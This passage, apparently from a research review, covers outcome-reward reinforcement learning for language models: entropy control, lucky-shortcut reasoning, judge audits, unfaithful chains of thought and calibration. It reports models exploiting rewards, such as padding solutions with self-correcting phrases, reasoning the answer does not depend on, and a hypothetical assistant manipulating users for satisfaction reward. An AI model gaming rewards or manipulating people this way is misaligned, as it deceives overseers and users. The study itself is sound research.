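Asymmetric clipping helped at first, but training gradually became unstable. The covariance methods have had mixed results since. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, KL-Cov had higher average accuracy than GRPO with the larger model but lower with the smaller one. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers reached the length limit. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training an AI agent with Clip-Cov after several other approaches had failed. Entropy declined only slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64.

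Asymmetric clipping preserves useful uncertainty only to the extent that the checker is reliable, because it allows the same increase in probability for an unlikely token that led to a lucky answer as for one that led to a sound solution.

The covariance methods probably act mostly on unlikely tokens in failed attempts, rather than on strategies the model already favors. A token's covariance is its log-probability relative to the average, multiplied by its relative advantage. Log-probability can't exceed zero, so even a token with a probability of 1 can be only slightly above average, whereas an unlikely token can be far below it. The most extreme values, which average 5.7, must therefore come mostly from unlikely tokens in failed attempts, where both factors are negative. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that the most extreme 1% of tokens accounted for 83% to 92% of the positive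 covariance in failed attempts by their GRPO models, but only about 10% in successful ones.

These methods mainly protect unlikely tokens from being penalized. Some of those tokens were good steps in attempts that later went wrong, and others were the errors themselves. The methods preserve existing alternatives, but probably do little to restrain a common strategy that works by coincidence and keeps earning reward.

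### Choosing where to allow more variety

Several methods published in 2026 are meant to control entropy more precisely. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies points in an attempt where the next token is uncertain, especially where the two most likely tokens have similar probabilities. It encourages entropy mainly at those points and adds a penalty if entropy falls below a set fraction of its initial level.

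A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method attempted each problem several times. Its most common answer was right 41.6% of the time on average over five benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for GRPO and 38.7% for a method that adjusts an entropy bonus for whole answers. The score fell to 38.3% when the penalty no longer targeted particular points. Accuracy in single attempts improved less, from 30.3% to 32.7%. A correct answer is more likely to win such a vote if the errors are spread over many answers, so some of the added variety was probably useful. But the points where the model is uncertain aren't necessarily the ones where it is wrong. If it confidently strikes out digits, the method doesn't encourage an alternative there.

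*STARE* gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in successful attempts whenever entropy is below a target, and one version also softens the penalties on unlikely tokens in failed attempts. Luo and colleagues report accuracy gains of 4% to 8% over DAPO and other methods on two AIME competitions, and more than 5,000 steps of stable training with 7-billion-parameter models. Xu and colleagues' method instead balances all the updates in a batch that lower entropy against those that raise it. If the first group is three times as strong as the second, the method halves the first and multiplies the second by 1.5. Both methods keep alternatives available without rewarding randomness itself, but they depend on the checker to identify which alternatives succeeded.

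Another option is to change which attempts the model learns from. DAPO uses asymmetric clipping, but it also discards groups in which every attempt received the same score and samples other problems in their place, so that more of each batch is useful for learning. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it had the highest accuracy of any training method on MATH-500 with the larger model but retained slightly fewer correct methods than GRPO. Batches with more mixed results can apparently speed up learning without preserving variety, though DAPO includes other changes too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling.

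Sampling helps more directly when it produces successes that would otherwise be missing. In the chest game, models learned to switch to the hammer more reliably when the researchers divided the same number of attempts into many small groups instead of a few large ones. The extra variety was useful because the hammer worked better. If striking out digits worked on every training problem, more varied sampling would produce more successes for dividing but no evidence against the trick.

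### Learning only from failures

The most surprising remedy is to stop rewarding success. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B either only on successful attempts, by making them more likely, or only on failed attempts, by making them less likely. They also tried a mixture in which successes had a tenth of their usual weight. The table gives results on the MATH test problems, in percent:

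| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| Mostly failures | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO's accuracy, with no loss at 256 attempts per problem, and entropy stayed close to its initial level. Training on successes alone made entropy fall quickly, and the model was already less accurate than the untrained one at four attempts per problem.

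A second experiment shows how reinforcing successes can keep a model from using a better approach. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long reasoning phase, in the mode without one. Training on failures raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with the reasoning phase. Training on successes did not improve accuracy, apparently because it reinforced the model's usual way of answering in that mode.

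Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect on other tokens. Rewarding a token takes probability from all its competitors, including good ones, while penalizing a token gives probability back to them, mostly to those that were already likely.

Making success more likely and making failure less likely are mathematically the same goal, because the two probabilities add up to one. Both push the policy in the same direction on average, so the difference in their effects must come from how the algorithm estimates that direction from a limited number of attempts. Training on successes keeps reinforcing whichever solutions happen to turn up, even on problems the model always solves, much as the linear reward-inaction rule does, while training on failures stops once the model no longer fails.

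Learning from failures reduces the narrowing caused by chance, but it doesn't remove the advantage of the strategy that starts ahead. Suppose a model strikes out digits in 30% of its attempts, divides in 20% and makes an error in the rest. Penalizing an error raises the scores of the two successful strategies in proportion to their shares, so striking out digits gains one and a half times as much as dividing. The model's remaining doubt about striking out digits is useful if that trick fails on some training problem. Otherwise, this method never penalizes the trick.

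### Connecting low entropy to a particular strategy

A model with low entropy will rarely try strategies other than the one it favors. If that strategy worked by coincidence, it will be harder to train away, even after the training tasks begin to include cases where it fails.

Low entropy doesn't show that the dominant strategy worked by coincidence, or that lucky rewards made it dominant. A policy with high entropy can still spread its probability over several unsound strategies. A model that almost always acts the same way also may not state high confidence or hold a false belief.

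To connect low entropy to a coincidental strategy, researchers would have to identify the strategy in advance and track how often the model uses it during training. None of the entropy studies above did this. Zhu and Kang came closer when they rewarded a model for its own mistakes, but they did not track each mistake either.

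## Audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

Entropy can show that a model has settled on a few solutions, but checking whether they are sound requires reading them. Several research groups have checked the reasoning behind correct answers, mostly in mathematics and usually with another language model as the judge. They disagree about whether training with outcome rewards makes unsound reasoning rarer.

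### Why lucky answers should wash out

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem suggesting that rewarding only the final answer also encourages sound reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$, GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely on average.

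The proof is short. If a share $p$ of the attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, the average reward is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantages of sound and unsound attempts are therefore

$$\alpha - \mu = (1-p)(\alpha-\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad \beta - \mu = -p(\alpha-\beta)$$

As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative.

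Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%, and the model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts. The average reward is 0.41, so the average advantage is +0.49 for sound attempts and −0.21 for unsound ones. An unsound attempt that reaches the right answer still gets +0.59, the same as a sound one that does. Unsound reasoning becomes less likely overall only because four unsound attempts fail, at −0.41 each, for every one that succeeds.

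These numbers are realistic. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled about 1,000 solutions to training problems from Qwen3-8B and had a judge model check every step. By their counts, solutions without a wrong step reached the right answer 92% of the time (194 of 212), and solutions with at least one wrong step did so 25% of the time (194 of 785). The premise holds by a wide margin on average. But these averages combine easy problems, where both steps and answers tend to be right, with hard ones, and the theorem requires the gap on each problem separately.

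### Where the premise fails

If a model trains only on the four fractions for which striking out the shared digit works, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Both average advantages are then zero, and the theorem gives no reason to expect sound reasoning to spread. Answers that are easy to guess also narrow the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, since a coin toss gets a true-or-false question right half the time.

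A flawed checker can reward some wrong outputs as if they were correct, such as wrong programs that pass weak tests. Zhang cites an audit of two public programming benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Wen and colleagues note that a model may have learned false beliefs in pretraining that happen to produce right answers, and that later training could reinforce the faulty reasoning.

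The theorem also treats all unsound reasoning as one group, which can hide a successful trick. In the example above, suppose that 10% of attempts use a trick that always gives the right answer, while the other unsound attempts, 60% of the total, succeed about 7% of the time. Unsound reasoning as a whole still succeeds 20% of the time, and sound reasoning still has an average advantage of +0.49, but the trick's advantage is +0.59. As training removes the unsound attempts that fail, the trick accounts for a growing share of those that remain, so $\beta$ rises. If it exceeds 0.9, as it eventually can, the theorem no longer applies. Wen and colleagues instead expect $\beta$ to fall as training corrects the model's mistaken beliefs.

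By the same argument, training would reinforce any feature that correlates with correct answers, including a shortcut, whether or not the feature helps. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues argue that training makes solutions longer because longer solutions are correct more often, and that this may explain why models overthink simple problems.

Wen and colleagues also assume large groups, but the average advantage of sound attempts is positive in small groups too, because whether one attempt is sound doesn't affect the others. With few attempts, though, single updates often move the model in the wrong direction. With the numbers above, about 16% of groups of four contain a lucky success and no sound one, so training on them reinforces only unsound reasoning. In groups of 16, this happens 0.6% of the time.

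### Counting only sound solutions

To test the idea on real models, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome-based training. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up in ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found with other models. The trained model stayed clearly ahead through 1,024 attempts in CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. Many of the base model's additional successes were lucky. In one, it assumed that a rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, but still reached the correct answer of 480.

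The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the untrained model could solve most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. There was no difference on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike those in training. A smaller model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions also showed no clear gain at large $k$ on AIME.

These results depend on the judge, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. It checked each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks or all three. The judge's errors probably aren't independent across checks, since the same model reads the same text each time. If they were, a judge that wrongly accepted 20% of flawed solutions on each check would accept only 0.8% on all three. Wen and colleagues inspected many cases by hand and found the judge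 reliable, but they acknowledge that the gains may instead come from the trained model learning to write reasoning in which this judge can't find an error.

Another of their tests relies less on the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the untrained model to imitate solutions from different stages of training. Copies that imitated later solutions were more accurate on AIME, and those that imitated the final model's solutions nearly matched its single-attempt accuracy. Even among solutions that the judge had marked as flawed, later ones were better to train on, which suggests that their flaws were less serious.

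But training also left many flawed solutions in place. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and tracked results on the training problems. After 400 steps, nearly all answers to most of these problems were right, but on the median problem the judge considered only about 70% of the right answers soundly reasoned. If nearly every attempt at a problem is right and about 30% are flawed, the flawed attempts must also be succeeding nearly every time, so $\beta$ had apparently risen to the level of $\alpha$ on these problems. With almost no failed attempts left for comparison, further training on these problems could do little about the remaining flaws.

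### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined such solutions more closely. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with outcome rewards, and four annotators then sorted its false positives into six kinds:

| Kind of false positive | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero |
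| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Testing a rule for 1, 2 and 3 and declaring it true for every number |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writing the correct $x = 1003$ after some confused steps, with no justification |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

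These strategies aren't all coincidental in the same sense. A student who forgets to check that $x$ isn't zero is using a method that usually works on other problems, while striking out digits usually doesn't.

To investigate where the right answers in solutions with miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. When the model's solution had contained a miracle step, the correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems, compared with 63% for the other kinds of false positive.

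Mang and colleagues think the model has memorized some answers from its pretraining data and jumps to them when a derivation fails. The difference between 83% and 63% fits this explanation but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove it. The model could also estimate an answer, or the problem could be simple enough to solve without written reasoning. The jump earns full reward in either case. If the model has memorized the answer, jumping to it will work every time the problem is repeated but fail on new problems.

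Larger models also produced false positives. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. False positives made up 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 by Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems, since these were chosen for being prone to unsound solutions. Nobody checked the same models before their reinforcement learning, so the figures don't show whether that training made false positives more or less common.

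### Whether false positives become rarer during training

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked three models before doing any training themselves and found that 20% to 40% of the models' correct answers were false positives, meaning that the reasoning behind them was flawed. They then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of false positives among its correct answers stayed at around 30%.

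If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, the theorem predicts a steep fall in the share of correct answers that are false positives. In the worked example, the share starts at about 34% and should fall to 9% once the model reasons soundly in 70% of its attempts.

The overall share of false positives may have stayed constant because some unsound methods kept succeeding and spread along with the sound ones. It may also have stayed constant because the set of solved problems changed. Ding and colleagues found that false positives are most common on problems the model rarely solves. As training lets the model solve harder problems, new false positives appear on them, so the overall share could stay constant even if the share on each problem fell. Their data can't separate the two explanations because they did not track individual methods.

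Researchers looked for this effect well before GRPO. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and paid people to check its reasoning. One version learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But 19.8% of the first version's correct solutions contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

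In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled the 6 to get the right answer for two days. The arithmetic is correct but the sentence makes no sense, and the reward did not penalize it.

When Uesato and colleagues added outcome-based training to the model trained to imitate people, errors in final answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%. The share of correct answers with reasoning errors went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. Like Ding and colleagues, they found more correct answers but no better reasoning behind them.

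Most of these findings are compatible, because the studies measured different quantities. Suppose training doubles accuracy from 40% to 80%, while 30% of correct answers remain false positives. The chance of a soundly reasoned correct answer rises from 28% to 56%, so CoT-Pass@K improves, as Wen and colleagues observed. But the chance of a false positive also doubles, from 12% to 24%. Both sound reasoning and rewarded coincidences become more common, mostly by replacing attempts that used to fail.

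Wen and colleagues found that the average share of sound solutions among correct answers rose throughout training, on easy and hard problems alike, while Ding and colleagues found almost no change. Both trained on problems from the same collection, but Wen and colleagues used a model more than four times as large, a different judge, and an average that counts every problem equally. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

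Mathematics may also be a favorable case for outcome rewards, as Uesato and colleagues point out. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so $\beta$ is low. In other fields, undesirable behavior can lead to success. For example, an assistant rewarded when users report being satisfied may earn more reward by manipulating them than by helping them.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

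A judge can call a solution sound even if the model didn't use it to find the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

For their first measure, causal importance, the researchers cut off the reasoning in a finished solution after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference, computed with a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. If the model is as likely to give its answer after a few words as after the whole text, the score is close to zero and the reasoning made little difference.

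Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning contains enough information for someone else to work out the answer. The researchers delete the final answer from the text and ask another model to find it twice, once with the original question and once without. The solution scores 1 if both results agree and 0 if they don't. A vague plan fails because the other model needs the question to find the answer.

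Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task that involved transforming a grid of numbers according to a list of instructions, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the instructions.

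To find out whether the reasoning had helped, they trained the model again without letting it reason. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the model trained without reasoning did about as well, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning did better by 18 percentage points.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One model's reasoning became incoherent partway through reinforcement learning and then disappeared, although the model still earned the reward for using the required format. Another version, first trained to imitate examples of reasoning, kept writing coherently under the same algorithm, and its accuracy rose from 38% to about 71%.

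Scores on these measures don't establish whether a model has learned a coincidental strategy. A model with low scores may have found a reliable way to compute the answer internally and kept writing because the format required it. A model that worked out 16/64 by striking out the sixes, and relied on that step, could score well on both measures. Yu and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the theorem, which concerns whether the written reasoning is sound. But they weaken audits that rely on written reasoning, because a judge can't find a bad strategy that the model never writes down.

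Two remedies worked in these experiments. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a few solutions by a stronger model. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy also improved. The second remedy, adding either measure to the outcome reward, needed no examples and kept accuracy about the same. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other too. Sufficiency still improved under a stricter test that removed any restatement of the question, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question into its reasoning.

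### Rewarding sound steps

Rewarding the reasoning itself lets researchers compare copies of the same model trained with different rewards, a comparison that before-and-after studies lack. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write grading criteria for each training problem and trained a small model to score solutions against these criteria from 0 to 10. They used this score in place of the outcome reward.

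They tested both copies on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved only if at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The copy trained on outcomes solved 26.7% of the problems, and the copy trained on the criteria solved 62.6%. Across their tests, the copy trained on the criteria made 71% fewer miracle steps (50 versus 175) and neglected fewer preconditions (113 versus 232). It made more irrelevant errors (118 versus 67), probably because longer solutions leave more room for small slips.

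This is good evidence that outcome reward leaves many unsound solutions that a different reward would remove, but it doesn't show that outcome reward made them more common than before training. Gemini also judged the final solutions, so its judgments could have favored the copy trained on its criteria. Mang and colleagues compared those judgments with human experts' and found no such bias. The scoring model was less reliable, since about 18% of the solutions it gave full marks were false positives.

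A single score for a whole solution still credits bad steps along with good ones. In the solutions that Xie and colleagues checked, 18.2% of the steps behind correct answers were wrong, and an outcome reward would have reinforced them. It would also have penalized the 49.9% of steps that were right in solutions with wrong answers. Xie and colleagues therefore had a judge link each criterion to a step, compared that step across attempts at the same problem, and added the result to the ordinary advantage for that step's tokens only.

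With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on six math benchmarks. It averaged 69.0% when the criteria produced one score per solution, and 67.3% with DAPO, which used no criteria. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, 46.7% of solutions had a right answer and no wrong step, compared with 34.5% with one score per solution, a difference of four solutions. The audit didn't include a model trained on outcomes alone.

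Penalizing every false positive from the start may slow learning. When Ding and colleagues tried it, the model improved more gradually at first but ended up more accurate. They concluded that flawed solutions can help a model learn while it can't yet produce sound ones. Their own method gives a sound success +1, a false positive 0 and a failure −1. In a group of eight with one sound success, two false positives and five failures, the average is −0.5, so each false positive has an advantage of +0.5. Once the group has five sound successes, two false positives and one failure, the average is +0.5 and each false positive has an advantage of −0.5. Training with this reward lowered the share of false positives, raised accuracy and took less than 20% longer.

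Models can exploit rewards for reasoning too. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model wrote down only the steps it was sure of. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, scoring whole solutions against the criteria raised the average number of self-correcting phrases from 0.9 to 25.4 per solution, apparently because the model earned credit for visible effort. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a very small model often contradicted itself when only its steps earned reward, and made the fewest serious errors when its steps and answers both earned reward.

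Checking every solution may also take too much work, but it may not be necessary. Moya and colleagues designed a correction that requires auditing only some responses. In their experiments, which included a language model, it made errors that the checker accepts less likely and correct responses more likely. Their analysis guarantees this only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward the checker still gives those errors.

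## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and rewards that make it match

An audit of a model's reasoning doesn't show how sure the model is of its answer, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Researchers usually have the model state its confidence as a number after each answer, then compare these numbers with how often it was right.

### What a reward for correctness leaves open

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is 0.6 whether it states a confidence of 5%, 60% or 100%, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

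The number starts to matter if the reward also includes a penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This penalty is called the Brier score and comes from weather forecasting. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted it from the ordinary outcome reward. If a model is right with probability $p$ and states $q$, its expected reward becomes

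$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Stating a confidence of 0.6 now gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20. The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Without the penalty, training doesn't, on average, push a confidence number stated after the answer in any direction, just as a coin-toss reward doesn't push the answer itself. Training in the chest game also rewarded good choices, not accurate beliefs. The number can still drift, because training changes the network that produces it. The reward directly affects the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

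### Measurements before and after training

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence, then averaging the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a model's stated confidence is 95% on every answer and 60% of the answers are right, its calibration error is 0.35.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent on household tasks in a text game. At every step the agent stated how likely it was to complete the task. One copy earned reward only for completing tasks and for writing its confidence in the right format.

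Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO and measured both the model's stated confidence and the confidence implied by its token probabilities.

Damani and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They rewarded this copy only for correct answers and did not ask for its confidence until after training.

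| Test | Accuracy before and after (%) | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, stated confidence | 20.1 → 18.8 | 0.419 → 0.429 |
| Five math benchmarks, token probabilities | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.311 → 0.248 |
| Five math benchmarks, stated confidence | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| HotpotQA, stated confidence | 39.7 → 63.0 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Six benchmarks unlike HotpotQA, stated confidence | 53.3 → 53.9 | 0.40 → 0.46 |

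The calibration error fell wherever accuracy rose substantially, but it can fall without any change in confidence. If a model's stated confidence is always 95%, its calibration error is 0.55 when 40% of its answers are right and 0.32 when 63% are.

If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives its average confidence. For the model trained on HotpotQA, this sum rises from about 93% before training to 100% after, both on HotpotQA and on the six other benchmarks. The trained model's other scores also match those of a model that always states 100%, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This implies that on the six other benchmarks, stated confidence rose by about seven points and accuracy by less than one, as one would expect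 if training produces unearned confidence. On HotpotQA itself, accuracy rose much more than confidence did.

Ma and colleagues' results differ between confidence measured from token probabilities and confidence stated as a number. On AIME 2024, average confidence from token probabilities rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across the five benchmarks, overconfidence, which counts only the groups in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated numbers. (By the paper's definition, overconfidence can't exceed the calibration error, yet 0.362 is well above 0.248, so the researchers probably averaged only over the overconfident groups.) Both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

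Ma and colleagues argue that outcome-based training inherently leads to overconfidence, because the reward is highest for a policy that always writes the same correct solution. But the analysis by Lochab and colleagues implies that a policy can earn the same reward while varying among correct solutions.

In the household game, training with outcome rewards barely changed the agent's calibration. The agent didn't get better at the tasks either, so the training may have been too short or too weak to have much effect.

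A reward for correctness also encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, because a model is scored no worse for a wrong answer than for admitting it doesn't know. Damani and colleagues cite results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, in which training for reasoning often made models worse at declining. But they also cite two studies in which reasoning models became better calibrated by thinking longer or examining their own reasoning.

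Training on human preferences can inflate confidence more directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier findings that reward models, which stand in for human graders, tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. This bias comes from the grader, so the findings aren't evidence about rewards that a program computes by checking responses against the correct answer.

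### When each question has only one outcome

The clearest case of outcome-based training producing false certainty involves events that depend on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event and scored each stated probability against a single outcome. A model that stated $\hat p$ received a reward of $\log \hat p$ if the event happened and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it didn't. This is also a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability should have given the highest expected reward.

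Their simplest experiment used 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". For each category the model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. After training with GRPO, it stated 99% for every category in which "yes" was more likely than "no" and 1% for all the others.

The second experiment used real data. Qwen3-4B had to predict whether turning down a particular gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The tests used genes that the model hadn't seen in training. The table gives the calibration errors:

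| Algorithm | Synthetic data | CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four algorithms learned from the same noisy outcomes, but only standard GRPO became badly calibrated, because it divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

All the attempts in a group face the same outcome, so the spread of their scores depends on what happened. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the attempts in a group state 70% while the other half state 90%. The table gives the advantage of stating 90%:

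| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, stating 90% loses about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event does, so the honest 70% scores better on average. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, and because the event happens more often than not, 90% then scores better on average. A prediction of 99% would beat 90% for the same reason.

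Bereket and Leskovec show that the bias is small while a model's predictions are spread evenly over the range. Once the predictions concentrate above 50%, scores vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does, so dividing by the spread of scores shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward. That pushes the predictions higher, which strengthens the bias. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar pattern for the Brier score but didn't train a model with it.

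Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, fixes the problem. Clipping made no difference, even with extremely tight limits. All four algorithms put the probability on the correct side of 50% about equally often (75% of the time on the synthetic data), so accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In the CRISPR experiment, it showed up in the reward on held-out questions, which began to fall early in the GRPO run.

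When an event with a 60% chance happens, a model that stated 99% earns a higher reward than one that stated 60%. The other three algorithms, PPO, RLOO and the modified GRPO, all received such lucky rewards but still learned the true rates, because the losses when the event didn't happen outweighed them. The experiment doesn't show that the division makes models overconfident about ordinary math answers, where the reward is pass or fail and the correct answer doesn't vary by chance.

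Turtel and colleagues (2025) applied outcome-based reinforcement learning to forecasts of real events. These forecasts have the same structure, since each question resolves only once, so the choice of algorithm should matter there too.

Preference training, a different method from outcome-based reinforcement learning, can distort probabilities in the opposite direction. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a small language model that accurately predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. They then trained it on comparisons in which a judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to the actual outcome.

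For example, a ball might roll left half the time and right half the time, but never stop in the middle. A judge choosing between the predictions "left" and "middle" picks "left" when the ball goes left and "middle" when it goes right, because the middle is closer to where the ball went. "Middle" therefore wins half its comparisons even though it never happens, and the model best satisfies the training objective by giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

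In the robot simulation, the trained model assigned 33% to 43% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. More comparisons didn't help. The predictions became more spread out, with an entropy of about 1.4 nats against a true value of 0.53, so the model was wrong but not overconfident. A copy trained on the actual outcomes stayed accurate, assigning only 0.4% to outcomes that never occurred. As with GRPO's division, the error came from how training used the outcomes, not from the noise in them.

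### Rewarding correctness and honesty together

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a model on HotpotQA with their combined reward and another with a reward for correctness alone. Their accuracy was similar, at 62.1% and 63.0%, but the first copy's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the second. On six other benchmarks, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the model before this training. A separate model trained to judge the second copy's answers had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other benchmarks.

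The reward explains most of this improvement. The copy trained with it also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers gave the ordinary copy the same instructions, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the copy trained with the reward to skip the analysis, its error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. The model was still somewhat overconfident on unfamiliar questions, where it sometimes gave contradictory answers in different attempts and was highly confident in each.

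Ma and colleagues dispute that this reward preserves accuracy. In their experiments, it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%. The drop across all five math benchmarks was much smaller, from 57.4% for a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence to 56.5% with the reward.

They attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. If a model's more confident attempts are right more often, then making right attempts more likely also raises its average confidence, which is the wrong direction for an overconfident model. But their derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target, although the same update raises it. If one attempt in a hundred changes from wrong to right, accuracy rises by one percentage point and average confidence by at most one, so the gap between them can't widen.

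The proposed remedy gives the tokens that state the confidence a separate reward and leaves the reward for the reasoning unchanged. In this experiment, the model trained with separate rewards averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. When both rewards applied to all tokens, accuracy was 57.3% and calibration error was 0.258. This comparison supports separating the rewards, regardless of why separation helps.

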